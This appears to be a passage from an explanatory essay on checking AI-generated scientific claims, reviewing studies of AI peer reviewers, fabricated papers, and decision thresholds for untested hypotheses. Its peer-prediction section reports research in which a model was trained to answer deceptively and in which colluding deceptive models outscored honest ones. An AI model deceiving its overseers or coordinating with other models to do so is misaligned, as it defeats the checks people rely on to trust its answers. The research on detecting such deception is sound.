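Shared errors may be a bigger problem with better models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Adding weaker models gives more independence but can reduce accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. However, a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for a vote of just the three models from different companies.

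### AI reviewers and planted errors

Voting works poorly when checkers make similar mistakes, but people do not need a vote to find an error. One reviewer who points out a real mistake is enough, even if ten others missed it.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. Running the same model three times did not catch any more. The systems still had some blind spots in common. If the eleven systems in Litvak's ranking had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have caught all 100 between them.

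The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers reported every measure and every exclusion, and no system flagged its absence. This is a serious gap for untested claims, because the developers of an AI-generated theory can easily leave out how many other theories the system tried first.

Combining reviewers also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not count. If ten reviewers each independently raise a false alarm on 10 percent of sound papers, about 65 percent of sound papers will get at least one, and someone will have to look into all those papers.

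Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did measure false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The best AI reviewer in astrophysics found 71 percent of the errors there, and a different one was best in machine learning, where it found 81 percent. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10 percent, and objections to the mathematics were the main source of false alarms. Tools helped in astrophysics. With the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 found 55 percent of the mathematical errors by reading alone and 71 percent when it could also run code and look up papers.

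These results are good by human standards. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that human reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had inserted. Those trials used different papers and errors, so the comparison is rough.

However, a reviewer could find the planted errors, such as a flipped sign or a misquoted result, by reading the paper and its sources. None of them was a false assumption about the world.

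### Whether AI reviewers reject false claims

In the example, the check's value came mostly from rejecting 90 percent of false hypotheses. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026) measured rejection directly by asking eight models about 17 medical hypotheses, such as whether one condition causes another. Four clinicians had judged 11 of these supported and 6 unsupported. Most models accepted all 11 supported ones, but none rejected more than 3 of the 6 unsupported ones, and some rejected only 1.

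Acceptance by one of these models therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2 at best. As the check in the example, the best model would have left about 500 false hypotheses alongside the 10 true ones. Six unsupported hypotheses are far too few for a precise estimate, and the models are old. The prompt also told each model to imagine it was trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis, which probably encouraged it to agree.

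In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI reviewers would accept research that never happened. They had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers with invented results, using five tricks separately and then all together. The tricks included claiming enormous improvements and hiding a gap in a proof. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, scored the papers. The researchers used 200 real conference submissions to set two acceptance thresholds.

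The researchers chose the stricter threshold so that the AI reviewers would accept about the same share of real submissions as the conference did, 32 percent. The reviewers accepted between 32 and 67 percent of the fabricated papers at that threshold, depending on the trick, and between 49 and 82 percent at the looser one. Papers that claimed enormous improvements did best at both thresholds. At the stricter one they were accepted about twice as often as real submissions, so a paper's acceptance was evidence that it was one of these fabrications rather than a real submission.

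At least one reviewer raised a concern about integrity in 31 to 52 percent of the fabricated papers, but reviewers that raised a concern often still gave the paper an accepting score. Jiang and colleagues then asked the models only to detect fabrication, using 50 real papers and 50 fabricated ones. o3 flagged 98 percent of the fabricated papers but also 84 percent of the real ones, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Current models are much stronger than the three in the study, but its results are still a good reason to test any AI reviewer on papers it should reject before relying on its approval.

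*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines a related weakness on a much larger scale. The team invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints to rate hypotheses that 26 AI models had proposed for the questions in their own papers, and 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. Every model proposed that there is no effect or no difference less often than the scientists did. Bao and colleagues suggest that scientists seldom publish such results, so models have few examples to learn from. The finding is about what AI systems propose, and does not show how often they reject a hypothesis. But the absence of an effect is the main alternative to many scientific claims, and an AI reviewer that seldom considers it may accept those claims too easily.

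In the same study, three AI models rated the hypotheses. Their ratings correlated with the scientists' at no more than 0.35, and most were in the upper middle of a nine-point scale. The scientists may not have been right either, since they rated a hypothesis as more probable when it resembled their own. Bao and colleagues also trained a model on the scientists' ratings. Given two biology hypotheses, it picked the one the scientist considered more probable 67 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the best existing models. The trained model is therefore a better substitute for an expert's opinion, but it may not be better at identifying which hypotheses are true.

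### Scoring answers when nobody knows the truth

Peer prediction is a way to score answers without knowing which are correct. It rewards an answer for helping to predict what other people will say. If several people have honestly examined the same thing, the truth influences all of their answers, so each honest answer helps predict the others.

In January 2026, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied this method to language models. An "expert" model estimates how probable another model's answer is, both before and after reading the answer that is being scored. The score is

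log P(other answer, after reading) − log P(other answer, before reading)

The score is about 0.92 if the estimate rises from 20 to 50 percent, and about −0.69 if it falls from 20 to 10 percent. The expert does not need the right answer, and it can be much weaker than the models it scores.

Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it with these scores as the reward. This restored most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Rewarding the model with a judge's direct opinion of each answer worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. Judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked against models more than 100 times the expert's size.

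The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.75 in physics but only 0.02 in the humanities. Stronger experts were not always better. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers scored slightly lower on average than wrong ones. All of these questions had known answers.

Peer prediction assumes that answers agree because they are true. If the models share a mistake, it also helps predict their answers, so the method rewards it. Chemists in 1900, for example, would have scored well for the mistaken claim that all chlorine atoms weigh the same. In one test with four models, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when one model was deceptive, but better when two or three were. A test with a much smaller expert gave better results. The mathematical guarantees do not cover models that work together to deceive, and models trained on the same papers could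 produce the same effect without coordinating.

When workers who label data copy answers from a chatbot, their answers may agree closely with each other but have only a weak connection to the truth. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking a chatbot the same questions and rewarding workers only for agreement beyond what its answers would predict. This works when people know something the chatbot doesn't, which may not be the case for a claim nobody can measure.

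In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved that a range of peer prediction methods cannot rule out uninformative agreement if people can coordinate on something easy to observe. They found it better to check a few answers against the truth and reward people for being right. A laboratory could do this with an AI system's testable hypotheses. But the system could probably identify the claims nobody will be able to check, so the reward might not make it more careful about those.

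### Accepting, pursuing and acting

A claim with a 7 percent chance of being true is probably false, so people should not accept it. They may still have good reason to investigate it, and sometimes to act on it.

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot decide from the evidence alone whether to accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. He wrote that people should want far more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

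Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists could simply report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. In 2000 Heather Douglas showed why this does not fully separate estimating the probability from deciding what to do. Pathologists had examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which showed cancer. A pathologist who is unsure about a slide has to classify it one way or the other before anyone can calculate a probability. Leaning toward cancer risks needless regulation, while leaning away from it risks people's health. Douglas also argued that people can use their values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but that wanting a claim to be true is not evidence for it.

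Suppose people gain *G* if they act on a claim that is true and lose *L* if they act on one that is false. Acting is better than doing nothing when the claim's probability is above

*L* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose there is a 7 percent chance that the imagined dementia drug works. If a healthy forty-year-old would gain three times as much from a drug that works as they would lose from the side effects of one that doesn't, the threshold for taking it is a 25 percent chance that it works, so they should not take it. Someone with a high inherited risk of dementia might gain nineteen times as much as they would lose. Their threshold is 5 percent, so taking the drug would be reasonable even though it probably doesn't work.

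For a laboratory deciding whether to study the drug, the threshold can be much lower. For a study that costs $1 million and would lead to $200 million in benefits if the claim is true, the threshold is a probability of 0.5 percent.

A check can be very useful even if 93 percent of the hypotheses that pass it are false. If a decisive experiment costs $1 million per hypothesis, testing all 1,000 would cost $100 million for each true one found. Testing only the 107 that passed one check would lower that to about $13 million, and testing only those that passed two independent checks would lower it to about $2.5 million. If the two checks made identical errors, the second would save nothing.

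Nobody has to build or prescribe anything based on Chandrasekaran's theory, so physicists lose little by waiting to accept it. Pursuing it mainly takes experts' time, and starting with the missing Hamiltonian takes little of it.

### What a new instrument is worth

A new measurement is useful for a decision only if some result would change the decision. Suppose a claim has a 7 percent chance of being true, and acting on it would gain $5 billion if it is true and lose $1 billion if it is false. Acting gains money on average only if the chance is above about 17 percent, so for now people do nothing.

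A perfect instrument would let them act only if the claim is true, which is worth 7 percent of $5 billion, or $350 million. If the instrument costs $300 million, it is worth building. Real instruments make errors. If this one confirms a true claim with probability *t* and a false one with probability *f*, and people act whenever it confirms the claim, its value is

*ptG* − (1 − *p*)*fL*

where *p* is the claim's present probability. With *t* at 90 percent and *f* at 5 percent, the value falls to about $270 million, and the same instrument is no longer worth its price.

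Even a cheap instrument can be useless. A positive result needs a likelihood ratio of at least about 2.7 to raise this claim's probability from 7 percent to the threshold, so an instrument with a ratio of 2 would not change the decision, whatever the result.

In basic science there is often no such decision, and nobody can reliably estimate the value of knowing whether space has finitely many states. Funders can still ask which theories people would stop pursuing after each possible result. An instrument that could rule out several theories is a better investment than one that could rule out none. The instrument may also test claims that nobody has made yet, which this calculation leaves out.

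### What people can write down now

People can prepare for a measurement long before anyone can make it. Here is what a record for the dementia drug might contain, with invented numbers.

| Entry | Example, dated December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Label | Untested: nobody has measured whether the drug prevents dementia |
| The claim's prediction | After ten years, people on the drug will have lost at least 20 percent less tissue in the brain areas that dementia damages than people on a placebo |
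| The rival's prediction | The drug only binds a protein in the blood, so the difference will be under 5 percent |
| Result that would end belief | A trial precise enough to detect a difference of 10 percent finds one under 5 percent |
| Present probability | 7 percent |
| History | One of 1,000 hypotheses from the same system, and the only check so far was a review by one AI model |

Supporters of the rival explanation should write its prediction themselves, because the claim's proposers may be tempted to write a weak one. Dating the prediction and agreeing on what result would make people stop believing an explanation make it harder to change the prediction or blame the instrument later.

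The last two entries become more useful as records accumulate. If people keep the records of failed claims too, they can eventually work out how often such claims succeed, which they cannot learn from the famous historical cases. They can also see which AI reviewers approved the same false claims, and so measure how correlated those reviewers' errors are on this kind of question.

Some records will have gaps. No available instrument could produce a result that would end belief in Chandrasekaran's theory, so the entry for such a result could instead be a proof that no suitable Hamiltonian exists.

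### What preprint servers and journals require

Current rules deal mostly with who is responsible for a paper. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) summarizes the rules of arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and mathematics. Authors must disclose significant use of AI to generate text and are responsible for everything in the paper. An AI system cannot be an author, and arXiv can limit people who submit too many papers. In late 2025 and January 2026, arXiv also required more new authors to get an endorsement from an established researcher. That may keep out some bad papers, but it also makes it harder for independent researchers to post good ones.

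The rules were a response to strain from rising submissions. From January to August 2026 the server received 230,322 papers, 26.8 percent more than in the same months of 2025. The number of people who submitted at least ten mathematics papers in that time rose from 107 to 289.

Journals have similar rules. Nature's publisher and the main committee of medical journal editors require human authors to take responsibility, disclose their use of AI and verify the content. It is unclear whether such policies change what people do. Nee and colleagues cite a study of 5,114 journals, about 70 percent of which had an AI policy. In that study, AI-written text followed similar trends in journals with and without a policy.

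None of the rules that Nee and colleagues describe requires authors to say that a claim is untested. A theorist can disclose the use of AI, take full responsibility and still present a currently untestable conclusion in the same way as a well-tested one. Later papers may then build on it as if it were established. A preprint server could reduce this risk by asking authors whether any available instrument can test their main claim. If none can, the server could ask for the claim's predictions and add a label beside the title saying that the claim cannot yet be tested.
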